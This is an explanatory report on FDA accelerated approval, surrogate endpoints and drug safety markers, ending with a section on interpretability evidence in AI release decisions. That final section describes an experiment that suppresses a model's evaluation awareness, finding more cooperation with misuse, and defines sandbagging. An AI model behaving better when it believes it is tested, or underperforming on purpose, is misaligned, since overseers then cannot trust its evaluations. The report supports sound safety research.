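"Reasonably likely" has no numerical threshold. Reviewers judge it from the biology of the disease, studies of patients and whatever trials exist. The trial in step 2 is often small. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer indications that the FDA had converted to ordinary approval. The trials behind the original approvals had a median of 143 patients, and 70 of the 102 had no comparison group. Most used the *response rate*, the share of patients whose cancer shrinks or recedes by a set amount.

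Under the 1992 rule, confirmatory trials would usually be under way by the time of approval, but the FDA had no clear power to insist on this. Companies also had little reason to hurry, because they were already selling the drug and a bad result could end those sales. Congress addressed this in December 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which made four main changes:

- The FDA can require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards.
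- The agency must set conditions for the trial by the date of approval. These can include enrolment targets and a completion date.
- Companies must report on progress about every six months, and a company that does not pursue its trial diligently breaks the law.
- A company that contests a withdrawal gets a meeting with the commissioner or a delegate and a written appeal, in place of the older and slower formal hearing.

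### How many of the drugs turned out to help?

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) is the best-known study of the pathway's results. It used public FDA data to identify 129 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2023. Of these, 46 were approved by the end of 2017 and had more than five years of follow-up. The study counted a drug as beneficial if it improved overall survival or quality of life.

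| Status after more than five years | Indications |
|---|---|
| Converted, with longer survival or better quality of life | 20 |
| Converted, with neither shown | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still under accelerated approval, after a median of 6.3 years | 7 |

43% of the indications had a confirmed benefit. The journalist Steve Usdin attacked the study in the trade publication BioCentury, arguing that a lack of survival data does not show that a drug fails to extend life. McIntyre (2024), in *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?*, partly agrees with him. She points out that two of the drugs the study criticised treat chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer for which the FDA regards certain laboratory measures of response as validated surrogates. Converting those approvals without survival data was consistent with the rules. The share of indications in which the drugs help patients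 may therefore be higher than 43%.

Tibau and colleagues found 166 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 (61%) to regular approval, 30 (18%) had been withdrawn, and 34 (20%) were still pending. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (2025) reports almost identical counts.

These results look better or worse depending on how benefit is measured. Of the 102 confirmatory trials behind the conversions, only 34 showed a significant improvement in survival. But Tibau and colleagues also scored the trials on a European scale that accounts for side effects, quality of life and delays in disease progression. On that scale, 46 of the 98 trials they could score showed a high benefit and 23 showed a low one.

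### What patients gained from early access

A success rate below half could still be acceptable if the successes are large enough. The strongest example is imatinib, which received accelerated approval for chronic myeloid leukaemia in 2001. In its main trial, about 89% of newly diagnosed patients who started on the drug were alive five years later. Many people with the disease would have died while regulators waited for survival results.

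In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated the total gain for patients on Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over, from drugs approved for 90 cancer indications between 2012 and 2020. For each indication, they estimated how many patients took the drug before the FDA converted or withdrew its approval, then used trial results to work out how much longer those patients lived.

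By the end of 2022, about 179,000 patients had gained a total of roughly 76,000 years of life. The average gain of about five months is a lot for advanced cancer, but three indications, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the total. Another 41 indications gave no gain, and four seemed to shorten lives. Just under half the patients took drugs for indications with no survival benefit, and 17% took them for indications that later lost their approval.

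Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. That figure ranged from about $26,000 for melanoma to $4.5 million for breast cancer. American analysts often consider $100,000 to $150,000 reasonable for a year in good health.

These totals depend on debatable assumptions. Naci and colleagues counted no survival gain for drugs without survival data, which may understate the total gain. When insurance records did not show what a patient had received a drug for, they assumed the use with a proven survival benefit, which may overstate it. They also measured only length of life, so a drug that relieved symptoms without extending life would count as having no benefit.

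Much of the waste came from slow confirmation. Breast cancer drugs that extended survival spent an average of 16 months under accelerated approval, while those that did not spent 36 months, which gave the ineffective drugs more time to reach patients. Tibau and colleagues found a similar pattern across cancers, with a median time to conversion to regular approval of 2.15 years for drugs with a survival benefit and 3.70 years for the others. Faster confirmatory trials would have preserved most of the benefit of early access and exposed fewer people to drugs that did not work.

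The strongest case for accelerated approval is that a few very good drugs can outweigh many useless ones, even if most of the markers are wrong. This depends on the FDA finding the useless drugs reasonably quickly, and a confirmatory trial can identify them only if it measures something better than the original marker.

### When confirmation rests on another surrogate

Many confirmatory trials do not meet this condition. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff looked at the evidence behind all 48 conversions in their full sample:

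| Basis for ordinary approval | Indications |
|---|---|
| Overall survival | 19 |
| Progression-free survival | 21 |
| Response rate, with or without how long the response lasted | 7 |
| Converted despite a negative trial | 1 |

Progression-free survival, the time before the disease gets worse or the patient dies, is itself a surrogate for overall survival, and a poor one in some cancers. McIntyre gives the example of BELLINI, a multiple myeloma trial in which the drug reduced the rate of progression or death by 42%, but the death rate was 19% higher than on placebo. The difference in deaths could have been due to chance, but someone who saw only the first result would have expected the drug to save lives.

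Response rate is further still from what patients care about, but the FDA has begun to rely on it more. It was the basis for none of the 28 conversions up to 2020 and 7 of the 19 from 2021 to 2023. These counts exclude the conversion after a negative trial. McIntyre describes the lung cancer drug capmatinib, which got accelerated approval in 2020 based on response rate and duration of response. The FDA converted the approval two years later based on the same two measures from the same study. The number of patients had grown from 97 to 160, but the study still had no comparison group. The extra patients made the estimate of tumour shrinkage more precise, but the study did not show whether the drug helped patients live longer or feel better.

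Conversion also makes it harder to correct a mistake. Cliff, one of the study's three authors, said in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that the FDA gives up significant leverage when it converts an approval. It becomes harder to get further trials finished on time and to withdraw the drug. A weak marker can therefore become permanent even after every formal step has taken place.

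The confirmatory trial may also involve different patients. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the ordinary approval was for a different indication from the original one, often the same cancer at an earlier stage of treatment. This is reasonable, because a drug that helps the sickest patients may help others more. But a success in the new group doesn't show whether the drug helps the original group, and after a failure the company can argue that it still does.

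When a confirmatory trial fails, a company can also point to a different measurement. Elevidys, a gene therapy for the muscle-wasting disease Duchenne muscular dystrophy, received accelerated approval in June 2023 because it raised levels of a shortened version of the muscle protein that patients lack. In the confirmatory trial, treated children gained 2.6 points on a movement scale over a year and those on placebo gained 1.9, a difference too small to count as a success. Sarepta, the manufacturer, emphasised better results on two secondary measures, how fast children stood up and walked ten metres. In June 2024 the FDA granted ordinary approval for patients aged four and over who could still walk.

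McIntyre raises a further difficulty when several drugs share one unvalidated marker. If one drug fails its confirmatory trial, the FDA has to decide whether the drug or the marker was at fault, as researchers did with torcetrapib and HDL cholesterol. The answer affects other drugs already on sale.

### Two Alzheimer's drugs and one marker

The FDA approved two Alzheimer's drugs, aducanumab and lecanemab, because they cleared amyloid plaque from the brain. The evidence that patients benefited was quite different for the two drugs.

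Biogen tested aducanumab in two large trials and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. With more data, one trial seemed to show that a high dose slowed decline by 22%, while the other showed no benefit. Amyloid fell in both trials. In November 2020, ten of the FDA's eleven outside advisers said that the positive trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. In June 2021 the FDA instead granted accelerated approval based on the drop in amyloid. It had not asked the advisers to consider that basis, and three of them resigned.

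Eisai's lecanemab got accelerated approval in January 2023 based on amyloid results from an earlier, mid-sized trial. Its confirmatory trial, which had already finished by then, followed 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's for 18 months and measured their memory and daily functioning on an 18-point scale, where a higher score is worse. Scores rose by 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo, a difference of 0.45 points (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.67), or 27% less decline.

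| | Aducanumab | Lecanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | June 2021 | January 2023 |
| Less decline at 18 months, compared with placebo | 0.39 points in one trial at the high dose, none in the other | 0.45 points |
| Confirmatory trial at the time of approval | Not started | Finished |
| Result | Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024 with the trial incomplete | Ordinary approval in July 2023 |

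Lecanemab's average benefit is real but small. Some researchers estimate that a patient has to change by about one or two points before the difference is noticeable. Supporters reply that this threshold applies to changes in one person, not to differences between groups, and that the benefit of slower decline may grow over several years. Scans showed brain swelling in 12.6% of patients on lecanemab and 1.7% of those on placebo. Most patients with swelling had no symptoms, but in rare cases it can be dangerous.

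Amyloid predicted the direction of lecanemab's effect, but the approval based on it left open whether the benefit was large enough to justify the risk, because only the confirmatory trial measured the size of the benefit. Lecanemab's success also does not show that aducanumab worked. The two drugs bind to amyloid in different ways, and gantenerumab, another antibody that removes amyloid, failed to slow decline in two large trials, though it removed less plaque than its developers expected.

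The FDA gave Biogen until 2030, almost nine years after approval, to submit confirmatory results for aducanumab. Biogen abandoned the drug for commercial reasons before then, so nobody knows what the trial would have found. Medicare had limited the drug's sales. In April 2022, Medicare announced that it would pay for amyloid antibodies with accelerated approval only when patients took them in certain trials, and would cover them more widely after ordinary approval. This gave companies with such drugs a strong financial reason to confirm the benefit.

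### Makena: twelve years from approval to withdrawal

Makena was an injection to prevent premature birth. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in February 2011 based on a trial of 463 women who had already had one premature baby. In that trial, 37% of the women on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% on placebo. Early birth was a surrogate for what mattered most, the baby's health.

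The confirmatory trial had started in 2009, before approval, but recruitment was slow. American doctors had begun to recommend the drug, and many women did not want to risk getting a placebo. Most of the 1,708 women who took part lived outside the United States. In the results, released in March 2019, about 11% of women in each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and about 5% of babies in each group died or had serious complications.

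| Period | What happened | Length |
|---|---|---|
| February 2011 to March 2019 | Waiting for the confirmatory results | 8 years 1 month |
| March 2019 to October 2020 | FDA reviews the results and proposes withdrawal | 1 year 7 months |
| October 2020 to April 2023 | The company contests the proposal until the FDA's final decision | 2 years 6 months |

The company argued that the women in the second trial were at lower risk than those in the first, so the drug might still help the original group. The argument had some merit, and the FDA's advisers voted only 9 to 7 for withdrawal in October 2019. At the formal hearing three years later, they voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal.

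The 2022 law should shorten the last period, since it replaced the kind of hearing that Makena's owner demanded. If the appeal had taken six months, the FDA would have withdrawn the drug two years sooner. But women would still have taken an apparently useless drug for about ten years, because most of the delay came from the trial. Makena also shows that starting the trial before approval is not enough, because once doctors can prescribe a drug, recruiting patients for a trial in which half of them may not get it can be hard.

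### A refusal: RGX-121

In February 2026 the FDA rejected RGX-121, Regenxbio's one-time gene therapy for Hunter syndrome. This inherited disease affects about 500 people in the United States, almost all of them boys. Patients lack an enzyme that breaks down a large sugar molecule called heparan sulfate, so it builds up in the body. The severe form of the disease damages the brain in early childhood.

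Regenxbio used D2S6, a component of heparan sulfate, as its surrogate endpoint. D2S6 levels in the fluid around the brain fell by 86% within 16 weeks, according to BioSpace's *REGENXBIO’s Hunter Syndrome Gene Therapy Fails To Win FDA Nod*. But in its rejection letter, quoted in BioSpace's *REGENXBIO’s Hunter Rejection Hinged on Inadequate Controls, Surrogate Endpoint*, the FDA found "insufficient evidence" that the marker was reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

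The surrogate was only one of the FDA's three main objections. Fierce Biotech's *FDA details rationale for rejecting rare disease gene therapy from Regenxbio* reports that the submission had data from 13 patients. The FDA doubted that all of them had the severe form of the disease, and any with the milder form might have done well without treatment. It also thought the patients differed too much from the untreated comparison group, particularly in age and cognitive ability.

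Joseph Muenzer, a specialist in the disease who consults for Regenxbio and its competitor Denali Therapeutics, told Fierce Biotech that heparan sulfate is a reliable surrogate. He called the focus on D2S6 a red herring, because laboratories usually measure four components, including D2S6, and add them up. In 2024, a group of experts had endorsed heparan sulfate for accelerated approval. A US health department spokesperson replied that the FDA's career scientists had made the decision, and that the company needed a new, reliable biomarker or evidence of clinical improvement.

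On 25 March, less than seven weeks after the rejection, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Denali's drug for the same disease based on total heparan sulfate. Technology Networks' *FDA Approves Therapy for Neurological Hunter Syndrome Symptoms* reports that Denali's trial enrolled 47 children. In the 44 with measurements at 24 weeks, the marker fell by 91% on average, and it reached the normal range in 93% of those tested. Denali's randomised confirmatory trial was more than 95% enrolled.

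Denali had a broader marker and more patients, and a different centre within the FDA reviewed its drug, so it is hard to say which difference decided the outcome. The confirmatory trial is a good reason to treat the two applications differently, whether or not it influenced the decision. If heparan sulfate turns out to be a poor surrogate, the FDA should learn this fairly soon from Denali's trial, which does not have Makena's recruitment problem.

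The FDA then seems to have changed its mind about RGX-121. In June, Regenxbio said that the agency now considered the company's existing clinical data sufficient for another application (Gardner, 2026, *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection*). If the company's account is right, the FDA reached opposite conclusions under the same "reasonably likely" standard within five months.

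In August the FDA halted testing of RGX-121 for the second time that year. *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy* (Alvarado, 2026) reports that scans had found masses on the spines of five patients who had received the therapy three to six years earlier. REGENXBIO said that the masses were probably benign and that the patients had no symptoms. In November the company was still collecting scans and follow-up data (REGENXBIO, 2026). The masses do not show that the FDA was right about the surrogate in February, because D2S6 could be an excellent measure of brain damage without predicting growths on the spine.

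### What makes an approval reversible in practice?

The most useful safeguard seems to be a confirmatory trial that is already under way at the time of approval. In the sample that Tibau and colleagues studied, conversion took a median of 2.78 years when the trial had started before approval and 5.59 years when it had not. Some of this gap is expected because a trial that starts sooner tends to finish sooner, and companies may also start early when they are confident in a drug. But the gap is large, and it stayed about as large when Tibau and colleagues included withdrawn drugs. If recruitment for a disease will collapse after approval, the FDA would do better to delay approval until enrolment is nearly complete, as it was for Denali.

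The trial must also be able to show that the marker was wrong. A trial that measures the same surrogate again, as capmatinib's did, cannot do this, however quickly it finishes. The trial should also include the kind of patients who already take the drug, or the company can dismiss a failure as Makena's owner did.

A deadline helps if it is short and missing it has consequences. Aducanumab's deadline was so distant that it put little pressure on Biogen. An American accelerated approval also stays in force until the company gives it up or the FDA withdraws it, so delay favours the company. In the European Union, the closest equivalent lasts only one year. Renewal can become routine, but the company has to apply for it each time.

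Finally, the regulator needs to be able to withdraw a drug's approval without a years-long fight, and it has to be willing to do so. The 2022 law improved the procedure, but it did not remove the pressure from patients and doctors who believe a drug works, and it cannot help much when the FDA itself accepts a weak result, as it did with Elevidys. Insurers can limit the damage by restricting payment until the benefit is confirmed, as Medicare did with aducanumab, though this also delays access to drugs that turn out to work.

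Withdrawing a one-time treatment, however quickly, protects only future patients. A child who has had a gene therapy cannot have it removed, whereas someone taking a cancer pill can stop if later results are bad. The case for waiting for better evidence before approval is therefore stronger for one-time treatments, even when a good confirmatory trial is under way. But waiting is also unusually harmful for children with Hunter syndrome, because the disease causes permanent brain damage.

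## Does stopping a drug take less proof than approving one?

Regulators approve drugs on the strength of markers, and they also keep drugs off the market because a marker suggests harm. An AI developer is in a similar position when it has to decide whether to release a model after a bad internal reading, such as a high score on a deception probe. This comparison is an inference, since the medical literature on warning markers is not about AI.

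Regulators act on less proof when they stop a drug than when they approve one. They can refuse a drug because it changes an electrical reading from the heart, even if no patient has been harmed. But they took more than 15 years to agree on a common way to use that reading.

### QT prolongation

With each heartbeat, an electrical signal makes the heart's main pumping chambers contract, and their cells must then recharge before the next beat. The *QT interval* is the time on an electrocardiogram from the start of the signal to the end of the recharging, usually around 400 milliseconds (ms). A drug that slows the recharging lengthens the interval and makes the heart more prone to *torsades de pointes*, a fast, twisting rhythm. Torsades often stops by itself, but it can turn into ventricular fibrillation and kill the patient.

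Doctors once thought a longer QT interval was a good sign in patients with rhythm problems, because some rhythm drugs work by slowing the heart's electrical recharging. The extra deaths in the d-sotalol trial, which ended early in 1994, did much to change this view.

By then, the hay fever drug terfenadine had shown that the problem went beyond heart drugs. *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development* dates the first recognised case of torsades in a patient on terfenadine to autumn 1989. Cardiologists had examined electrocardiograms during the drug's development, but according to Pater (2005), in *Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment*, they missed its effect on the QT interval, allegedly because they measured the interval by eye or with callipers.

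The danger was also hard to see in people who took terfenadine alone. *Beyond Body Weight* explains that the body normally converts nearly all of the drug into a harmless product, fexofenadine, before it can affect the heart. Some antibiotics and antifungal drugs, as well as grapefruit juice, block the enzyme that does this, so terfenadine builds up in the blood. The FDA eventually asked the manufacturer to withdraw it, and it left the market in 1998. *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect* notes that the approval of fexofenadine as a safer alternative was an important reason for the request. Patients therefore lost very little from the withdrawal.

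Cisapride, a heartburn drug, had a similar problem. Between 1993 and 1999, the FDA received reports of 341 patients on cisapride with a prolonged QT interval or a serious arrhythmia, and 80 of them died. Over a third had also taken a drug that blocks the enzyme that breaks cisapride down. Voluntary reports cannot prove that cisapride caused any particular death, but the pattern fitted the mechanism, and the manufacturer ended general sales in the United States in 2000.

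### From the first warning to a common standard

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Autumn 1989 | Doctors recognise the first case of torsades with terfenadine |
| 1993 | Regulators, academics and companies meet to discuss whether QT prolongation is helpful or harmful |
| December 1997 | European regulators issue the first guidance on testing new drugs for it |
| November 2002 | The FDA and its Canadian counterpart propose a dedicated study for new drugs |
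| May 2005 | The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH) adopts a common guideline, E14 |

The first guidance took eight years, and the common standard, E14, took fifteen and a half. Little of the delay came from the ICH, the body through which regulators and drug companies from Europe, the United States and Japan agree on shared rules. It finished E14 in about two years, whereas most of its guidelines take three or four.

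Regulators acted before the standard was set in 2005. Terfenadine and cisapride had both left the American market years earlier. Regulators did not need an agreed threshold to remove a drug already linked to deaths, but they needed one to screen every new drug. Acting on a warning in one case can therefore take much less time than agreeing on a general rule.

### What E14 asks companies to show

The FDA's edition of *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) recommends a "thorough QT study" for most new drugs that reach the bloodstream. Healthy volunteers take either a placebo or the drug, preferably at well above the normal dose. Another group usually takes a drug known to lengthen the QT interval by about 5 ms. A study that cannot detect this effect would probably miss a similar one from the new drug.

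The interval also shortens when the heart beats faster, so researchers correct it for heart rate. Two common formulas, in which $RR$ is the time between beats in seconds, are

$$QTc=\frac{QT}{RR^{1/2}}\ \text{(Bazett)}\qquad\qquad QTc=\frac{QT}{RR^{1/3}}\ \text{(Fridericia)}$$

At 80 beats a minute, $RR$ is 0.75 seconds. Bazett's formula then corrects a measured QT interval of 360 ms to 416 ms, while Fridericia's corrects it to 396 ms. This 20 ms difference is larger than many of the drug effects that worry regulators. Bazett's formula overcorrects at high heart rates, so a drug that only speeds up the heart can look dangerous.

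| Average lengthening | Risk according to the guideline |
|---|---|
| About 5 ms or less | Does not appear to cause torsades |
| Between about 5 and 20 ms | Inconclusive, though some of these drugs have been linked to arrhythmias |
| More than 20 ms | Substantially more likely to cause arrhythmias |

A study counts as negative only if the upper end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the drug's average effect is below 10 ms. Suppose a drug lengthens the QT interval by an average of 6 ms in a study. If the upper end is 9 ms, the result is negative. A smaller study might find the same 6 ms but have an upper end of 11 ms, which would make the result positive. Uncertainty therefore counts against the drug, as it does when a company has to prove that a drug works.

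After a positive result, the company usually has to collect more electrocardiograms in later trials, but the result does not mean that the drug causes arrhythmias. Substantial QT prolongation can still justify refusing approval even if nobody in the trials had an arrhythmia, particularly when patients already have good alternatives. A company can't dismiss the warning by pointing out that its trials had no cases of torsades, because this arrhythmia is so rare that trials often miss it even with drugs known to cause it.

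### Using drug concentration to predict the effect

The original method compares the drug and placebo groups at each time point and takes the largest average difference. This requires many volunteers, because each comparison uses only a fraction of the data and the largest of several noisy results tends to be too high. The alternative is to relate the effect to the concentration $C$ of the drug in the blood, in its simplest form with a straight line:

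$$\Delta\Delta QTc=a+bC$$

The left side is the change in QTc from baseline, minus the change on placebo. Researchers fit the line to all the readings and use it to predict the effect at the highest concentration a patient is likely to reach. That could be the concentration in a patient who breaks the drug down slowly, the situation that made terfenadine dangerous.

ICH approved this method on 10 December 2015 (ICH, 2022). Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025), in *FDA's insights*, examined 424 QT study reports that the FDA reviewed between 2016 and mid-2024. Thorough QT studies whose main analysis used concentration had median sample sizes 35% to 67% smaller, depending on the design. Companies can also use data from early trials in place of a thorough QT study. Such substitutes rose from 6% of reports in 2016 to 39% in 2023.

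Since 2022, regulators have also given a formal supporting role to laboratory evidence about how a drug affects the heart. The human study of nirmatrelvir, one of the two drugs in the Covid treatment Paxlovid, had only 10 volunteers and did not reach the drug concentration usually required. The FDA still accepted the study as a substitute for a thorough QT study because a test on the relevant potassium channel and a study in monkeys both raised little concern. The evidence about mechanism filled a gap in the human data but did not replace them.

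The line can be misleading when researchers don't know the mechanism. With the drug macimorelin, the QT effect appeared after the concentration peaked. A model that allowed for the delay would have predicted a smaller effect at lower doses. But an FDA reviewer checked another study and found that the effect followed the same course at two lower doses as at the high one.

### Did the marker stop safe drugs?

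Lane and Tinker credit E14 and its companion guideline on laboratory tests with keeping dangerous drugs off the market, but also describe concerns that the tests are oversensitive and not specific enough. For example, verapamil, an old heart drug, blocks the same potassium channel as terfenadine but rarely causes torsades, probably because it also blocks calcium channels, which offsets the effect. A company that rejected every strong blocker of the potassium channel would have rejected verapamil. Researchers have proposed tests that cover several channels and combine the results in a computer model of a heart cell.

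Ji and colleagues, who work at the FDA, acknowledge the worry that companies have abandoned promising drugs. They also say that the FDA has not had to remove any drug from the American market for torsades since adopting the guidelines, although their source for this dates from 2013. This record is encouraging, but it would look the same if the rules had also stopped many safe drugs.

Nobody knows how many safe drugs the marker has stopped. Companies often drop a compound after a bad laboratory result, so patients never take it and no one learns whether it would have hurt them. A marker used for approval is easier to check, because patients then take the drug and researchers can see what happens. An AI developer, by contrast, can keep testing a model after deciding not to release it.

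### Hy's law

Drug-induced liver failure is also too rare for most trials to detect. The liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman observed that when a drug damages liver cells badly enough to cause jaundice, at least one patient in ten dies. The FDA turned this into a rule known as *Hy's law*. A patient meets it if all of the following are true:

- An enzyme that leaks out of damaged liver cells, usually ALT, rises to at least three times the upper limit of normal.
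- Bilirubin, a waste product that the liver removes from the blood, rises to more than twice the upper limit.
- There is no initial sign of a blocked bile flow, which can also raise bilirubin.
- Doctors find no other explanation, such as viral hepatitis.

Raised ALT and bilirubin together predict severe liver injury much better than raised ALT alone. Many drugs, including statins, raise ALT in some patients but very rarely cause liver failure. Because the liver has a lot of spare capacity, damage to liver cells raises bilirubin only once it is extensive. Hy's law is unusually reliable for a marker because a patient who meets it already has a serious form of the injury that regulators want to prevent.

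The rule also lets a company detect the risk with far fewer patients. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 patients. A company would need to test about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If ten patients meet Hy's law for each one whose liver fails, the company would need only about 3,000 to have the same chance of seeing a Hy's law case. The FDA's 2009 guidance considers one Hy's law case in a company's trials worrying and two highly predictive of severe injury in wider use.

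Ximelagatran, a blood thinner intended to replace warfarin, shows how the rule works. In its long-term trials, 37 of 6,948 patients on the drug had the combined rise in ALT and bilirubin, compared with 5 of 6,230 in the comparison groups. The difference is about 0.45 percentage points. If a tenth of those extra cases progressed to liver failure or death, that would be one for every 2,200 patients treated. The FDA refused to approve the drug in 2004, largely because of the liver findings. Ximelagatran went on sale in parts of Europe, but AstraZeneca withdrew it in 2006 after another patient developed severe liver injury.

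The diabetes drug troglitazone might never have reached the market if the FDA had applied the rule strictly. Two of the 2,510 patients who took it in the North American trials developed liver damage and jaundice. By the same arithmetic, that rate suggests severe injury in about 1 of every 12,500 patients. The FDA approved troglitazone in January 1997, and reports of liver failure soon followed.

### Kidney markers

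QT prolongation and Hy's law entered drug regulation through guidelines, not the FDA's qualification programme. The main safety markers to come through that programme concern the kidneys. Doctors usually check for kidney damage by measuring creatinine, a waste product in the blood, but its level may not rise until the kidneys have lost much of their function.

In 2008 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency accepted seven urine markers that detect kidney damage earlier, but only for studies in rats. The FDA did not qualify a set for use in people until 2018. *Biomarkers in osteoarthritis* (Hunter, Collins and colleagues, 2023) describes that set as a combined measure of six urine markers that changes before the damage becomes irreversible. It is qualified only for early trials in healthy volunteers, when there is already some concern that the drug could harm the kidneys.

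Of the eight qualified biomarkers that Collins and colleagues counted in July 2025, four were safety markers and none were surrogate endpoints. This fits the idea that warnings are easier to accept. Part of the reason is that researchers can give rats a known kidney poison and examine the kidneys within days, whereas testing a marker for fractures takes years. Even so, extending the kidney work from rats to people took a decade.

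### When is stopping the better choice?

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a probability $p$ that a drug is harmful. Let $M$ be the cost of releasing a harmful drug (a missed harm) and $F$ the benefit that patients lose if the regulator stops a safe one (a false alarm). The expected cost is $pM$ for releasing the drug and $(1-p)F$ for stopping it, so stopping is better when

$$pM>(1-p)F\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

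If a false alarm loses patients 100 years of healthy life and a missed harm loses them 1,900, the regulator should stop the drug when the chance of harm is above $100/2{,}000$, or 5%, and release it only when the chance that it is safe is at least 95%. Stopping takes less proof because a missed harm loses 19 times as many healthy years as a false alarm.

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 such drugs are harmful, and that a marker flags 90% of the harmful drugs and 10% of the safe ones.

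| Per 1,000 drugs | Harmful | Safe | Chance that a drug in this row is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |
| Not flagged | 2 | 882 | 0.2% |

Most flagged drugs are safe, but the regulator should still stop them, because the share that are unsafe, 15.5%, is well above the threshold. Stopping all 116 loses $98\times100=9{,}800$ years of healthy life from the safe drugs and saves $18\times1{,}900=34{,}200$ from the unsafe ones.

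The same marker may be too weak to clear a drug that is already under suspicion. If half the drugs were harmful to begin with, 10% of those the marker did not flag would be harmful, so the regulator should not release the unflagged drugs. A reading can therefore justify holding a product back even if it is too weak to justify a release. This is the best argument for giving weight to interpretability findings before anyone has validated them for approval, but it only works if developers know roughly how often the readings are wrong.

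### Where the asymmetry weakens

**Stopping a drug takes more proof when a false alarm would do more harm.** If a false alarm would lose patients 900 years of healthy life instead of 100, the threshold for stopping rises to $900/2{,}800$, or 32%, and a flagged drug with a 15.5% chance of being harmful should go ahead. For example, arsenic trioxide lengthens the QT interval and can cause torsades, but the FDA approved it in 2000 for a leukaemia that would otherwise kill many of the patients who take it. The E14 guideline likewise says that decisions should depend on how dangerous the disease is and what other treatments exist.

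A regulator can reduce the harm from a false alarm by choosing a milder response. Under E14, regulators respond to a small QT effect with more monitoring and refuse approval only for larger ones. Similarly, an AI developer could delay a release for further tests when interpretability evidence is too weak to justify cancelling it, whether or not anyone would halt a system on internal evidence alone.

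Milder responses can still be expensive if they affect many people. Bouvy, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2012), in *The cost-effectiveness of drug regulation*, modelled the effect of the E14 guideline on a typical antipsychotic that lengthens the QT interval. The guideline was not worth its cost under any of the assumptions they tried. Most of the cost came from monitoring the hearts of people who took the drug, so smaller QT studies would do little to change the result. The result may not apply to drugs whose users need less monitoring.

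**False alarms are frequent.** If the marker flagged 40% of safe drugs instead of 10%, it would raise 392 false alarms for every 18 correct ones. Only 4.4% of flagged drugs would be harmful, just under the original 5% threshold, so the regulator should ignore the marker. ALT alone raises too many false alarms, and adding bilirubin largely fixes this.

A false alarm becomes more likely as a developer runs more checks. If 20 independent probes each had a 10% chance of a false alarm on a safe model, a developer that stopped whenever any probe raised an alarm would block about 88% of safe models. Real probes are unlikely to be fully independent, so the true figure would probably be lower, but the developer would still need to decide in advance which readings justify stopping.

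Once a drug is on sale, patients may depend on it, so withdrawing it does more harm than refusing to approve it would have. The burden of proof also shifts from the company, which had to show that the drug was safe enough to approve, to the regulator, which has to make the case for removing it. Regulators therefore tend to try warnings and restrictions first, as the FDA did with cisapride.

The British distributor of the diabetes drug troglitazone, for example, withdrew it in December 1997, within months of launch, but the drug stayed on sale in the United States until March 2000. The FDA added warnings and asked doctors to test patients' livers regularly, while reports of liver failure continued. By the time it asked the company to withdraw the drug, two similar drugs that seemed safer for the liver were available, including rosiglitazone.

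## What weight do interpretability findings carry in AI deployment decisions now?

A worrying interpretability finding could in principle justify holding back an AI model, but we found no public example of a developer stopping, delaying or approving a release mainly because of one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained its main release decisions in 2026 by citing what a model could do or had already done.

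Interpretability findings have so far been supporting evidence in deployment decisions. Most of what outsiders know about their use comes from Anthropic, which releases each new model with a *system card*, a long document describing the tests the company ran. Other developers may use interpretability without reporting it.

### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, describes an experiment on evaluation awareness:

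1. Researchers gave the model pairs of prompts. In the most important pair, one prompt described an AI undergoing a test through a simulated conversation, and the other described an AI having a conversation with a user.
2. They recorded the activations for both prompts at each layer $l$ of the model, meaning each stage in its chain of arithmetic, and subtracted one set from the other:

$$v_l=h_l(\text{test})-h_l(\text{conversation})$$

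3. While the model went through a set of safety tests, they subtracted a small amount of this difference from its activations:

$$h_l'=h_l-0.1\,c\,v_l$$

4. They compared the model's behaviour with and without the change.

The constant $c$ puts the difference on the same scale as the model's typical activations. Anthropic chose 0.1 because it was roughly the strongest setting that did not make the output degenerate. Any disturbance to the activations might change behaviour, so the researchers also subtracted differences unrelated to testing, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. One was the difference between a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

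| Test | Effect of suppressing awareness |
|---|---|
| Automated audit, in which another Claude model runs and scores the conversations | Moderately more misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful standing instructions |
| Blackmail, framing someone for a crime, sabotaging research | Stayed near zero |
| Misleading users on request, flattery | Stayed near zero |
| Questions about practical biology | No significant change in accuracy |

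The biology questions tested for *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly to look less dangerous. In the audit, most of the increase came from the pair of prompts described above, and three other measures of awareness had much smaller effects. With its awareness suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more often than unmodified Opus 4.5 but less often than unmodified Sonnet 4.5, both of which Anthropic had already released.

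Anthropic called the increase modest and gave two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in the real world than it appeared in testing. Or the model may spot misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. It would then do the same with real requests, and the experiment would have removed a useful defence.

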